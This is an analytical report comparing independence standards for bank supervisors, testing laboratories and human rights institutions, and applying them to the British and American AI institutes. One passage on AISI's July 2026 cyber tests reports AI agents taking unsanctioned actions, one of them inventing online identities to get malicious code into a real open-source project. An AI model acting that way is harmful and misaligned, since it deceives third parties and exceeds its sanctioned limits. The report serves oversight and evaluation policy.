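The main independence problem in Iceland was the budget. In 2020 the country merged its financial supervisor into the central bank, which inherited the old agency's funding arrangements. Money for supervision still had to pass through the finance ministry and parliament, and the IMF's *Iceland* (2023) concludes that this hampered the central bank's access to it. The finding belongs under criterion 6. An arrangement like this can weaken supervision even if no minister interferes in a decision about a particular bank, so a reviewer who looked only for interference would miss the problem.

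Assessors graded Switzerland materially non-compliant with Principle 2 in 2014, before its banking crisis. They judged that FINMA, the Swiss bank supervisor, had too few resources for its tasks, according to *Good Supervision Revisited*, a paper by IMF staff (Adrian, Moretti and colleagues, 2023). In 2019 the IMF urged the Swiss authorities to rely less on external auditors for supervisory work, citing conflicts of interest and risks to objectivity. The banks chose and paid these auditors, who in many cases also validated the models that the largest banks used to calculate their own risks. Private evaluators that AI developers hire to test their models are in a similar position.

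Credit Suisse lost its depositors' confidence in March 2023, and the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to UBS. Adrian and colleagues attribute that year's bank failures to long-standing faults in management and strategy that supervisors did not adequately identify or correct. We can't conclude that a better grade on Principle 2 would have saved the bank, because FINMA also lacked powers, which fall under other principles.

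The next graded assessment, the IMF's *Switzerland* (2025), still found significant legal gaps, particularly in FINMA's ability to intervene early and enforce its decisions. FINMA had already asked for stronger powers, including the power to fine banks, in its December 2023 report on Credit Suisse. FINMA and its critics therefore wanted some of the same changes, which only the legislature could make. A supervisor in this position may find a bad assessment useful because it can show the finding to parliament.

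### How often countries fall short

Adrian and colleagues reviewed 60 assessments completed between 2012 and June 2023 and found that countries met Principle 2 less often than any other Core Principle. The most common weakness in the institutional setting for supervision was insufficient independence, followed by lack of resources. The independence problems usually involved the appointment and dismissal of the supervisor's head or government influence over key decisions. In nearly a fifth of jurisdictions, legal protection for supervisory staff was absent or significantly deficient.

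The problem extends beyond poor countries. The IMF's *Let Bank Supervisors Do Their Jobs* (2019) reported that almost no country complied fully on independence and resources. *Regulatory independence and financial stability* (Sowerbutts, 2025) cites the IMF as finding that independence is inadequate in 80% of countries. It does not define "inadequate", and the figure would be much less alarming if it included countries graded "largely compliant".

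IMF staff also record influence by industry, but they don't identify it as one of the most common weaknesses. It may be rarer than influence by government, or it may be harder to find, because anyone can read a law that lets a minister dismiss the head of the supervisor, while an examiner who is lenient with a future employer leaves little evidence.

In the United States, commercial banks help choose the directors of the Federal Reserve's district banks, which also supervise banks. The 2015 assessment urged the authorities to review commercial banks' practice of placing their own officers on these boards. In 2023, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank was a director of the San Francisco Fed until the day his bank failed.

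### Whether independence makes banks safer

Fraccaroli and colleagues tested whether banks become sounder after their supervisor gains independence. Their measure of independence covers three areas: how the government appoints and removes the supervisor's head and how long the head serves, whether the supervisor needs government approval for binding rules, and whether the government approves its budget. They identified reforms that increased independence between 1999 and 2019 and combined them with data on more than 3,000 banks in about forty countries.

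As their main outcome they chose the share of a bank's loans that borrowers are failing to repay. In simplified form, they estimated

share of bad loans = α + β × (reform in the previous year) + controls + fixed effects.

The reform variable is 1 if the country increased its supervisor's independence in the previous year and 0 otherwise. The controls include the bank's size and capital and the country's growth and inflation. The fixed effects are meant to remove lasting differences between banks and countries, as well as changes that affect every country in the same year.

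The estimate of β was −2.8, with a standard error of 0.24, which means that after a reform the share of bad loans was 2.8 percentage points lower than the model would otherwise predict. The result held for both larger and smaller banks, and with the United States, Greece and Indonesia excluded. Banks also became somewhat more efficient, but their profitability did not change significantly.

The reforms probably did not cause all of this. Governments often change supervision after a crisis, when bad loans might be about to fall anyway, and the reforms in the sample peaked in 2003 and 2011. The year fixed effects control for a worldwide recovery but not for a recovery in a single country. Bad loans also fell suspiciously soon after the reforms. A supervisor can make banks write off bad loans within a year, but better lending decisions would take longer to reduce them.

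The lending result adds to the doubt. Loan growth fell by 0.177 after a reform, which the paper describes as 0.18 percent. But the researchers measured growth as a difference in natural logarithms, so the coefficient implies lending about 16% lower than it would otherwise have been. A change in a supervisor's statute seems unlikely to reduce lending that much in a year. More probably, something else was also affecting lending in the countries that passed reforms.

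The 2025 journal version addresses some of these problems. It uses the level of legal independence instead of a yes-or-no variable for reforms, and its index covers 98 countries. In a World Bank blog post, the researchers report that more independence was still associated with fewer bad loans in a sample of over 2,500 banks in 69 countries. They also used instrumental variables, a method that tries to isolate differences in independence that the state of the banks could not have caused. According to Sowerbutts, a one-unit rise in the index was associated with a fall of 0.4 percentage points in the share of bad loans. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 2.8, which was for a reform of any size. The relationship was less certain during crises, when it would be most valuable.

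This index, too, measures only independence from government. The researchers acknowledge that banks could still capture an independent supervisor through bribes or job offers. In the later version, they found that independence could backfire where supervisors were very powerful, and they suggest industry capture as a possible reason. Their work is reasonable evidence that independence from politicians helps bank supervision.

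### Grades compared with recommendations

Having to give a grade makes it harder for assessors to be vague than it was for the IAEA's team in Tokyo in 2007. A Basel assessor in the same position would have had to make findings on each criterion, choose a grade and explain it in writing. But a team that believed the ministry's account might well have chosen "largely compliant". The IMF's assessors make mistakes too, and missed serious weaknesses in several countries before the 2008 crisis.

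A drawback of grading is that governments care about their grades, so they have a reason to argue over the word "largely" instead of discussing the budget. The Basel Committee tries to counter this by telling readers to give more weight to the comments than to the grade.

Unlike the IAEA's visiting teams, the IMF and the World Bank are permanent assessors. They keep the results of earlier assessments, so IMF staff could review 60 of them and identify the principle that countries most often fail. An IMF employee also has less reason than a visiting regulator to worry that the host will later review her own agency. But the governments the IMF assesses are also its shareholders, and they still decide whether to accept an assessment against the Core Principles.

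### The five questions for bank supervisors

The Core Principles apply to a country's whole system of supervision. The supervisor is responsible for its own conduct, but ministers and legislators control the law, its head's term and often its budget. Recommendations in a detailed assessment must therefore identify the institution responsible for each action.

Principle 2 has nine criteria. An outsider could check fairly easily whether the head has a minimum term, whether the government published its reasons for a dismissal, and whether the law protects staff from lawsuits. Assessing whether the supervisor has adequate resources and is free from interference requires judgement.

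The evidence consists of laws, budgets, internal documents, interviews and the supervisor's record of using its powers. It can show that a supervisor is more or less independent than its statute suggests, but is less able to show that the supervisor has come to share the banks' view of what is safe.

The IMF and the World Bank are the most prominent assessors, but the Basel Committee also allows self-assessment, peer review and assessment by private consultants. The assessors decide the grade, and the authorities can record their disagreement.

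A country that fails Principle 2 gets a low grade and a list of recommended actions. Neither the IMF nor the Basel Committee can suspend a supervisor for lack of independence, and FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, continued to license and supervise banks after Switzerland's poor grade in 2014.

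## Laboratories and human rights institutions: benchmarks for bodies without regulatory power

A body that tests AI models by agreement with their developers has more in common with a testing laboratory or a national human rights institution than with a regulator. The standards for the independence of nuclear regulators and bank supervisors exist largely to protect their powers to shut a reactor or close a bank. Laboratories have no such powers, and many human rights institutions can investigate and recommend but not compel, yet both have international standards for their independence. A laboratory that measures lead in drinking water, for example, is required to protect its results from pressure by the people who pay for them.

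### Impartiality in a testing laboratory

The international standard for laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish jointly. IEC (2017) describes it as covering the competence, impartiality and consistent operation of laboratories of any size.

The standard defines impartiality as the "presence of objectivity", according to NIST's *Impartiality*, an entry in a glossary for forensic scientists. Objectivity means that the laboratory has no conflicts of interest or has resolved them so that they don't harm its work. A laboratory with a conflict can therefore still comply. According to the glossary, the drafters took the definition from the standard for certifiers and deleted "independence" from its list of related terms. The version for inspection bodies, in another NIST entry, keeps the word. The drafters probably removed it for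 laboratories because many belong to the manufacturers whose products they test.

Clause 4.1, which the online guide *4.1 Impartiality* summarises, requires a laboratory to

- organise and manage its work so as to safeguard impartiality;
- have a management that is committed to impartiality;
- take responsibility for it, and not let commercial, financial or other pressures compromise it;
- keep identifying risks to it, including risks from its own relationships and those of its staff;
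- show how it eliminates or minimises each risk it finds.

The last two requirements matter most in an assessment. Suppose a laboratory earns 60% of its income from one client. The standard sets no ceiling, so this alone is not a failure. But the laboratory has to recognise the risk and address it, perhaps by taking payment before the results are known and having a second scientist check them without knowing whose sample it was. The assessor then decides whether that is enough. Unlike the nuclear and banking standards, ISO/IEC 17025 requires the body to write much of its own list of threats. This works well for threats that the drafters of a standard would not have foreseen, but the laboratory may leave out those it would rather not notice.

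### Three types of inspection body

A separate standard, ISO/IEC 17020, covers inspection bodies, such as firms that check lifts. An inspector examines an item and decides whether it meets requirements, sometimes by professional judgement rather than fixed measurement. Some AI evaluation is closer to inspection than to laboratory work.

ISO/IEC 17020 asks for impartiality in much the same words as the laboratory standard, but it also classifies bodies by their independence. The 2012 edition had three types, and IAS's *Understanding ISO/IEC 17020 Handbook* (2021), from an American accreditation body, has a section on each. An invented evaluator called Alder, which checks whether AI models help users break into computer systems, could belong to any of them:

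- Type A: Alder is a non-profit organisation with no ties to any developer. It tests models for whoever asks, and its staff do not build models.
- Type B: Alder is a separate department of a developer. It tests only that developer's models, and its staff take no part in building them.
- Type C: Alder is a unit of a developer that tests its parent's models and also sells tests to other companies. Its staff may build models as well, but they may not test the ones they built.

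The *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026) from NATA, Australia's accreditation body, sets out the current conditions for type A inspection bodies. The body and its staff may not design, make, supply, buy, own, use or maintain the item they inspect or a competing one. The body also may not have links to a company that does any of these things if the links could influence an inspection. Shared owners, board appointees or managers can count as links, and so can contracts.

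If a developer bought part of Alder, Alder's type would depend on whether that developer could affect a test result. If Alder released a model of its own, it would lose type A status because it would compete with its clients. The ban on use is more awkward because an evaluator may well use a commercial language model to write test code or grade answers, and a literal reading would disqualify it from inspecting that model or its rivals. An accreditation body would probably read the rule less strictly, but it would have to decide which uses to allow.

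The 2026 edition merges types B and C into "type non-A". A non-A body must separate inspection from its other work, and the same person may not both design and inspect an item unless the rules of the inspection scheme explicitly allow it. Type B was stricter because it kept inspection staff out of design altogether. Anyone relying on an AI test report would want to know whether Alder was a department kept separate from development or a unit whose staff move between building and testing, but they could not learn this from the new label alone.

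The types are not grades, and according to European Accreditation's *Question 32.7 Other standards* (2016), the owner of a certification scheme decides which type the scheme requires. According to its *Question 27.1 Type A Independence* (2014), the conditions for type A also apply to government inspection bodies, and a body with the power to impose fines can still meet them. A government AI institute could therefore seek type A classification whether or not it counted as a regulator.

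The confidentiality rules would be a bigger problem for a public-interest evaluator than the independence rules. Under the 2026 text that NATA summarises, an inspection body must tell the client in advance what it intends to publish. It must keep everything else it learns confidential unless the client has made it public or agrees to its release, or a law or contract requires disclosure. These rules are reasonable for lift inspections, but under them Alder could satisfy every condition for type A, find that a model was dangerous, and have no right to tell anyone except the developer.

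### Checks on the accreditation bodies

A laboratory can announce that it follows ISO/IEC 17025, but cautious customers want accreditation. An accreditation body sends assessors who read the laboratory's records, interview its staff and watch them work. Under ISO/IEC 17011, accreditation bodies may not sell the kinds of testing or inspection they accredit, or advise laboratories on how to pass. They must fully reassess each laboratory at least every five years.

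Accreditation bodies check one another through international peer evaluation. A team from foreign accreditation bodies examines the host's files and accompanies its assessors on laboratory visits to see how they handle a real case. A body that passes can sign a mutual recognition arrangement, and the other signatories then treat its accreditations as equivalent to their own. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) built this arrangement for laboratories and inspection bodies, with re-evaluation at least every four years. ILAC also writes guidance to make assessments more uniform. Its *Application of ISO/IEC 17020:2012 for the Accreditation of Inspection Bodies* (2020), for example, offers a possible format for analysing risks to impartiality.

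As in the IAEA's missions, evaluators know that their hosts may one day evaluate them. But the signatories have a reason to be strict, because one lax member makes everyone's certificates less credible. Money is a bigger concern. If Alder sought accreditation, developers would pay Alder and Alder would pay the accreditation body. EU law limits the resulting pressure by giving each member state a single, non-profit national accreditation body. In the United States several such bodies compete, so a laboratory that expects one body to be strict can apply to another.

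### Certifying a management system

In July 2025, ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for one kind of AI auditor, the bodies that certify AI management systems. An AI management system is the set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and records that an organisation uses to run its AI work. Certifiers audit these systems against ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements, such as what auditors must know about the technology, to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems.

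That general standard, unlike the nuclear and banking standards, gives a length for the waiting period. A certifier may not assign an auditor who has advised the client on its management system, but the standard recognises a gap of at least two years as a remedy. An AI benchmark could copy this rule almost unchanged.

But an auditor can certify a developer's management system without ever running a model. Suppose a developer has a written procedure for testing each model before release, follows it and keeps good records. The auditor can certify the system after reading the records and questioning the staff. The auditor should ask whether the developer has assessed its risks properly, but the certificate can be valid even if the developer's tests are too weak to reveal that a model helps people build weapons. The auditor's independence from the developer doesn't solve this problem, because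 the auditor hasn't been asked to find out what the model can do.

### Paying clients and unsettled methods

Two features of the ISO standards make them not well suited to tests of the most advanced models. The first is that they allow the client to pay for the test. They bar some arrangements, such as paying inspectors in a way that influences the results, but they treat a fee from the company whose product is being tested as one more risk to manage.

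Product testing has long worked like this, and a ban would leave many laboratories without customers. But the same clause protects an AI evaluator less than it protects a water laboratory, which can find another client if it loses one over an honest result. The evaluator has only a few developers to choose from and depends on them for access as well as money. The IMF's objection to Switzerland's bank-paid auditors applies here too.

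A laboratory standard also relies on laboratories already knowing how to test. Chemists who measure lead in water have agreed procedures and reference samples with a known lead content, and can compare results by sending the same sample to several laboratories. Evaluators of advanced AI models have no reference model whose level of danger is already known. A score can also change with the wording of the prompt, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts it gets. Two impartial evaluators could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and an accreditation assessor might be unable to tell which had made a mistake.

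An assessor can check impartiality before the methods of AI evaluation are settled. No theory of AI evaluation is needed to ask who owns Alder, who pays it, which of its staff used to work for the developer and who read the report before publication. ISO/IEC 17025 also lets laboratories use methods they developed themselves, provided they validate them.

This reply is mostly right, but it has two weaknesses. First, a laboratory gets accreditation for particular tests, so under the present system Alder could not obtain it for impartiality alone. Someone would have to separate the impartiality clauses from the rest of the standard and assess evaluators against those alone. Second, unsettled methods give a biased tester more room to favour a client. If Alder wanted to please a client, it could give the model ten attempts at a task instead of a hundred. Nobody could call this an error, and Alder's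 records would show no fault. An assessor could partly address this by requiring evaluators to record their methods before a test begins and to explain any later change.

### The Paris Principles

The Paris Principles, the UN standard for national human rights institutions, deal with a different threat, since the government that created such an institution is the most likely to interfere with it. The institutions drafted the principles at a meeting in 1991, and the UN General Assembly adopted them in 1993.

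The powers they require are modest. An institution must be able to take up any question within its remit, hear witnesses, obtain documents, and publish its opinions and recommendations. The power to handle individual complaints is optional. The Principles nevertheless set real conditions for independence:

- The institution needs enough money to have its own staff and premises, and to avoid financial control that might affect its independence.
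- An official act must appoint its members for a specific term.
- Its membership must reflect the different parts of society that work on human rights.
- If government departments are represented, their officials may take part only as advisers.

These conditions would suit a body that only investigates and reports. In that respect, the Paris Principles are a better model for AI institutes than anything in the nuclear or banking standards, although they would need further conditions for independence from companies.

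The Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions (GANHRI) grades its members every five years through its Sub-Committee on Accreditation, which includes representatives of institutions from Africa, the Americas, Asia-Pacific and Europe. An A means full compliance with the Paris Principles and a B means partial compliance. The New Indian Express' *Understanding deferral of global recognition to India's human rights watchdog* counted 88 institutions with an A and 32 with a B in 2024.

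An institution with an A grade has the right to speak in the UN Human Rights Council and before the committees that monitor human rights treaties. It can also vote and hold office in GANHRI. An institution with a B may attend GANHRI's meetings but not do either. Neither grade changes an institution's legal powers at home.

The committee can also defer its decision, in which case the institution keeps its existing grade. Grades become final only after institutions have had a chance to challenge them before the Bureau, GANHRI's governing body. For instance, GANHRI's *Report and Recommendations of the Session of the Sub-Committee on Accreditation (SCA)* (2023) covers a session that ended on 27 October 2023. Its recommendations became final by 29 November, except the one on Myanmar, whose commission had challenged it.

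### The Indian commission

India's National Human Rights Commission first received an A in 1999. The committee deferred the commission's review in 2016, renewed the A in November 2017, and deferred the review again in 2023 and 2024.

One of the committee's main objections concerned who investigates complaints. Indian law requires the central government to supply the commission with a senior police officer and any other officers it needs. These officers investigate human rights violations, including those by the police. In its 2023 findings, which GANHRI published, the committee saw a "real or perceived conflict of interest" and asked the commission to press for a change in the law that would let it appoint its own investigators.

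According to the committee's 2024 findings on the GANHRI site, the commission replied that it alone selected the officers, that they worked under its direction, and that it had investigated and sanctioned 792 police officers for human rights violations. The committee noted this reply and repeated its recommendation. It treated the secondment itself as the problem, and its findings on the police do not identify any investigation that a seconded officer had spoiled. Under this approach, a reviewer has to find only the means of changing a decision, not a decision that was changed, a point that the IAEA's requirement leaves open.

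In March 2025 the committee recommended B status. By then the commission had drafted a regulation that would let it choose investigators from outside the police, and it reported that the government had agreed in principle. The committee's findings, again from GANHRI, acknowledge these steps. But the committee did not count them, because the documents had arrived after the deadline and the law had not changed. Basel assessors also do not count promised legislation.

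Some of the committee's other complaints concerned the commission's behaviour. In findings that GANHRI also published, it criticised the commission for failing to show that it dealt with violations against minorities at a systemic level, and for not speaking out publicly. These criticisms are an attempt to judge actual independence. A watchdog that stays silent about its own government may be afraid of it, and a reviewer can observe silence more easily than fear. But silence is ambiguous evidence, since a commission might also prefer to work in private or disagree with its critics about what is happening.

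The commission challenged the recommendation with the support of its counterparts in Jordan, Ghana, Rwanda and Zimbabwe, according to Human Rights Watch's *GANHRI Bureau Must Uphold SCA's Downgrade Recommendation for the NHRCI* (2025). The Bureau considered the challenge in Tbilisi on 3 and 4 December 2025 and rejected it. Human Rights Watch's *GANHRI Members Should Sustain Pressure for Reforms at the Indian Human Rights* (2026), a joint statement by ten organisations, adds that the committee's final decision was then postponed from April to November 2026 and that the Indian commission's chair is a member of the Bureau. In a system of peers, a body under review can therefore belong to the body that hears its appeal, though the Indian commission still lost its challenge.

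The committee met from 9 to 20 November 2026 and renewed Kenya's A status, as The Standard's *KNCHR retains top global human rights accreditation ahead of 2027 polls* reports. India's result is less clear. In early December, *Justice Ujjal Bhuyan flags recommendation of international body to downgrade NHRC* (Joshi, 2026) still called the downgrade a recommendation, which would be normal if the period for challenges had not ended.

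The Indian chair has dismissed the Paris Principles as mostly concerned with "cosmetic" matters of institutional design, and has suggested replacing GANHRI as the overseer of accreditation. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Maggetti's results on formal independence give his first point some support, as does the committee's demand about police officers, which calls for a change in the law. His argument is weaker because the committee also examined how the commission used its freedom, and was dissatisfied with that too.

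A stronger criticism is that the process is slow. The committee first raised concerns about the commission in 2011, and the commission still had an A fourteen years later when the committee recommended a B. The prospect of losing the A apparently did lead to a draft regulation, which several earlier rounds of recommendations had failed to produce. AI models may be obsolete within a year, so outsiders would learn very little about a testing institute's current report from a grade that takes this long to change.

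### The five questions for both systems

| | Accreditation under the ISO standards | Grading under the Paris Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it address? | The laboratory, inspection body or certifier. Its clients have no duties. | The state, which must supply a legal basis and money, and the institution, which receives the grade. |
| What criteria does it set? | The body must identify and control risks to its impartiality. Type A inspection bodies must also avoid specific ties to the makers and users of what they inspect. | The institution needs a legal mandate, adequate funds, fixed terms, transparent appointments, a pluralist membership and freedom from government control. |
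| What evidence counts? | Assessors use contracts, ownership records, risk analyses, interviews and observed work. | The committee uses laws, the institution's written answers, an interview, UN reports and submissions from outside groups. |
| Who judges? | An accreditation body judges, and foreign accreditation bodies evaluate it in turn. | A committee of fellow institutions judges, and the institution can challenge its recommendation before GANHRI's Bureau. |
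| What follows from failure? | The body can lose its accreditation, which hurts only if customers or laws demand it. | The institution can lose its A, and with it speaking rights at the UN and a vote in GANHRI. It keeps its powers at home. |

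## The British and American institutes: whether voluntary testers count as regulators

Neither the British nor the American AI institute can order a company to hand over a model or keep one off the market, so they are not regulators by the nuclear and banking standards. But ministers and developers act on the institutes' findings, so it is worth checking how much of a regulator's protection the institutes have and whether they need the rest.

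### AISI inside its ministry

AISI, the British institute, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began with a meeting in Downing Street in 2023, which The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI's abilities were accelerating, and he announced the institute that November. Few other people could have briefed him as well at the time, but the companies that AISI tests had a part in its origins.

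The AI Security Institute (AISI) says on its website that it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. A developer that dislikes a report can't cut this money, but a minister could. Ministers also want to make Britain a global hub for AI investment, according to the law firm TLT (2026). The IAEA advises governments not to let a ministry that promotes nuclear power decide the nuclear regulator's budget, and AISI is part of a ministry that promotes AI.

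Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanks her for building the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages companies to build data centres. She stepped back from both full-time roles for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair. Because she advised the prime minister, AISI's warnings probably got a better hearing than a separate agency's would have. But the nuclear convention requires an effective separation between regulating an industry and promoting it, and Leung's two posts combined testing with promotion.

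Many of AISI's senior people come from the companies it tests. In mid-2026 its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University, and Leung had led OpenAI's governance team. People also move from government to the companies. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025), a letter from the committee that then vetted former ministers' jobs, concerns Sunak's plan to become a paid senior adviser to Anthropic. In a September 2026 letter on the UK Parliament website, a committee chair expressed concern that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role. A rule that covered only AISI's own staff would not have applied to Sunak, who had decided to create the institute.

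The AI Security Institute (AISI) is also a research partner of some developers. Its home page announces a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind, and its news pages list a partnership with ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company, and a coalition that has raised £27 million for research on making AI systems behave as intended. AISI says its work includes supporting companies' "safety-related decisions". In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan describes working directly with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities. This work is useful, but it means AISI could recommend a repair to a model's safeguards and later test the repaired version. ISO's rules for certifiers bar a company's recent adviser from auditing it, to prevent this kind of conflict.

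AISI's publications are better evidence of its actual independence than its place in the ministry is. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports results unfavorable to both Anthropic and OpenAI. In 122 cyber test runs between 25 and 28 July, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents, 17 by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One Mythos agent invented online identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, and AISI identified no real-world harm.

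These results also suggest that AISI itself should be accountable to someone, because its tests can accidentally affect outsiders. To measure the most the models could do, it had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. As a result, the agents reached some people and systems that were not part of the test.

Other publications are less specific. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes a report that draws on tests of more than 30 models but aggregates the results, so readers can see how the technology is advancing but not which company's safeguards failed.

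AISI answers to Parliament mainly through ministers. As secretary of state, Peter Kyle promised to update both Houses on its work. The Business and Trade Committee asked in July 2026 to meet the institute directly. In September it complained, in a letter on the UK Parliament site, that AISI had taken almost two months to respond and had then proposed a date when members would be away. This was probably a scheduling failure rather than evasion. But under the Basel standard, a supervisor should account for its work in return for its independence, and an institute that wanted more autonomy would have to respond to Parliament more promptly.

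### The access episode of 2026

AISI gets its models through voluntary agreements, and events in the United States showed how little these guarantee. On 12 June, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone until the controls ended on 1 July, according to the University of Surrey. But Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) describes the controls as only partially lifted. The school's researchers told MPs that month that Britain depended on commercial relationships that others could alter or withdraw.

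In early September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report with the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in the House of Commons on 9 September, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have the model Claude Mythos 5.1. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes AISI as saying that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had it. De Zoete pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. He credited the institute's "trusted relationships" with developers, as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

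On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Mint, a senior official justified the request by saying that these were American companies and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early tests of Astra, unless the American review had finished first.

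The White House's reported request that OpenAI and Anthropic withhold models from British testers is fairly well supported, although the detailed account comes from anonymous sources. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* describes Politico's sources as a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* reports in Greek that Anthropic had also said, when it announced the model, that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to partners at home and abroad.

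On 12 October, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. Argon is the only model he named, and it is Google's. Politico's report concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so naming Argon doesn't show that AISI had regained access to their models. The Indian Express reports that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites The Telegraph for the claim that access returned after 17 days. That is the interval between Politico's story and The Telegraph's on 11 October, but Anthropic's model had been missing since early September at the latest.

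Narayan credited weeks of talks with the US government and the companies, including at the UN General Assembly and at a gathering the King hosted in Scotland. Most inspectors do not need that much diplomacy to get access to what they inspect. He also said that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Anthropic doesn't seem to have refused access in retaliation for AISI's July results, although retaliation for a bad report is the usual worry about voluntary access. Its explanation covered every organisation outside the United States. The pressure reportedly came from a foreign government, and the companies may have been quite willing to share. But for about two weeks outsiders had only Anthropic's explanation to go on, and there may be no leak to Politico after the next refusal.

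### The letter to the prime minister

AISI gave its bluntest public advice that autumn in the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which de Zoete and his fellow director Nate Burnikell wrote on 29 November. The four-page letter concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the directors as saying that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", because companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. Though "highly uncertain", they believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. According to UA.News'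 *British PM to create AI committee*, the letter warned that signs of self-improvement might appear only after it had begun.

Burnham cited the letter to Parliament's Liaison Committee the next day. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for an agreement among G20 countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He had already spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

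The letter is good evidence that AISI can take a warning to the head of government, which is one of the IAEA's conditions for effective independence. It is weaker evidence that AISI can say something unwelcome, because Burnham wanted AI at the top of his G20 agenda and, as stated in the letter, AI companies had issued similar warnings. Stronger evidence would be a letter that embarrassed the prime minister, or that criticised by name a company whose next model AISI hoped to test. The decision to publish would matter more in those cases, and in November Burnham himself asked AISI to publish.

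### CAISI and the Commerce Department

The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, an agency of the US Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major models before and after release. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and gave it new instructions. According to NIST, these include writing guidelines on the security of AI systems and helping industry develop voluntary standards. NIST also wants CAISI's international work to promote innovation, "reflect American values" and counter authoritarian influence.

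The Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts CAISI's allocation at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget. The article also refers to CAISI by a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

CAISI's declared role as an advocate for US interests makes some of its findings harder to use. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, less capable and less secure than American ones. The finding may be entirely right, but a reader in a third country choosing between an American model and a Chinese one has to rely on a body that, according to its parent agency, represents the American side. Sound methods only partly solve this problem, because the evaluator still chooses which models to compare and on which tasks.

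In 2026 the Commerce Department also began to act more like a regulator of AI models. The June directive to Anthropic was a legal order that changed who could use a product. In July Constantin (2026) reported, in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By September, according to Politico's official, American review before foreign testing was standard policy. The published accounts refer only to US agencies or authorities in general, so it is unclear whether CAISI does the reviewing. Either way, the commerce secretary oversees CAISI and can also restrict a model's export. A developer considering whether to refuse CAISI a model knows this, so its agreement with CAISI is less voluntary than the text suggests.

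### The criteria applied to both institutes

The table applies the main nuclear, banking and laboratory criteria to each institute. "Unknown" means only that the evidence beside it doesn't show whether the institute meets the criterion. Staff contracts or access agreements might settle the question quickly.

| Criterion | AISI (United Kingdom) | CAISI (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis: legislation sets out the body's independence (Basel) | Unmet. It is a directorate of a ministry. | Unmet. The commerce secretary renamed it and changed its tasks without new legislation. |
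| Budget, amount: enough money for its work (IAEA, Basel) | Met, as far as an outsider can judge. It has £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff. | Unknown. About $10 million a year is little beside AISI's budget, but sufficiency depends on how much CAISI has to test. |
| Budget, control: no body that promotes the industry decides it (IAEA guide) | Unmet. It belongs to a ministry that promotes AI. | Unknown. Congress votes NIST's money, so the answer depends on who decides CAISI's share. |
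| Head's tenure: a minimum term, and dismissal only for reasons in law (Basel) | Unmet. No statute establishes the post. An interim director was in charge in mid-2026, and de Zoete had replaced him by September. | Unknown. The 2025 reorganisation suggests that protection is weak. |
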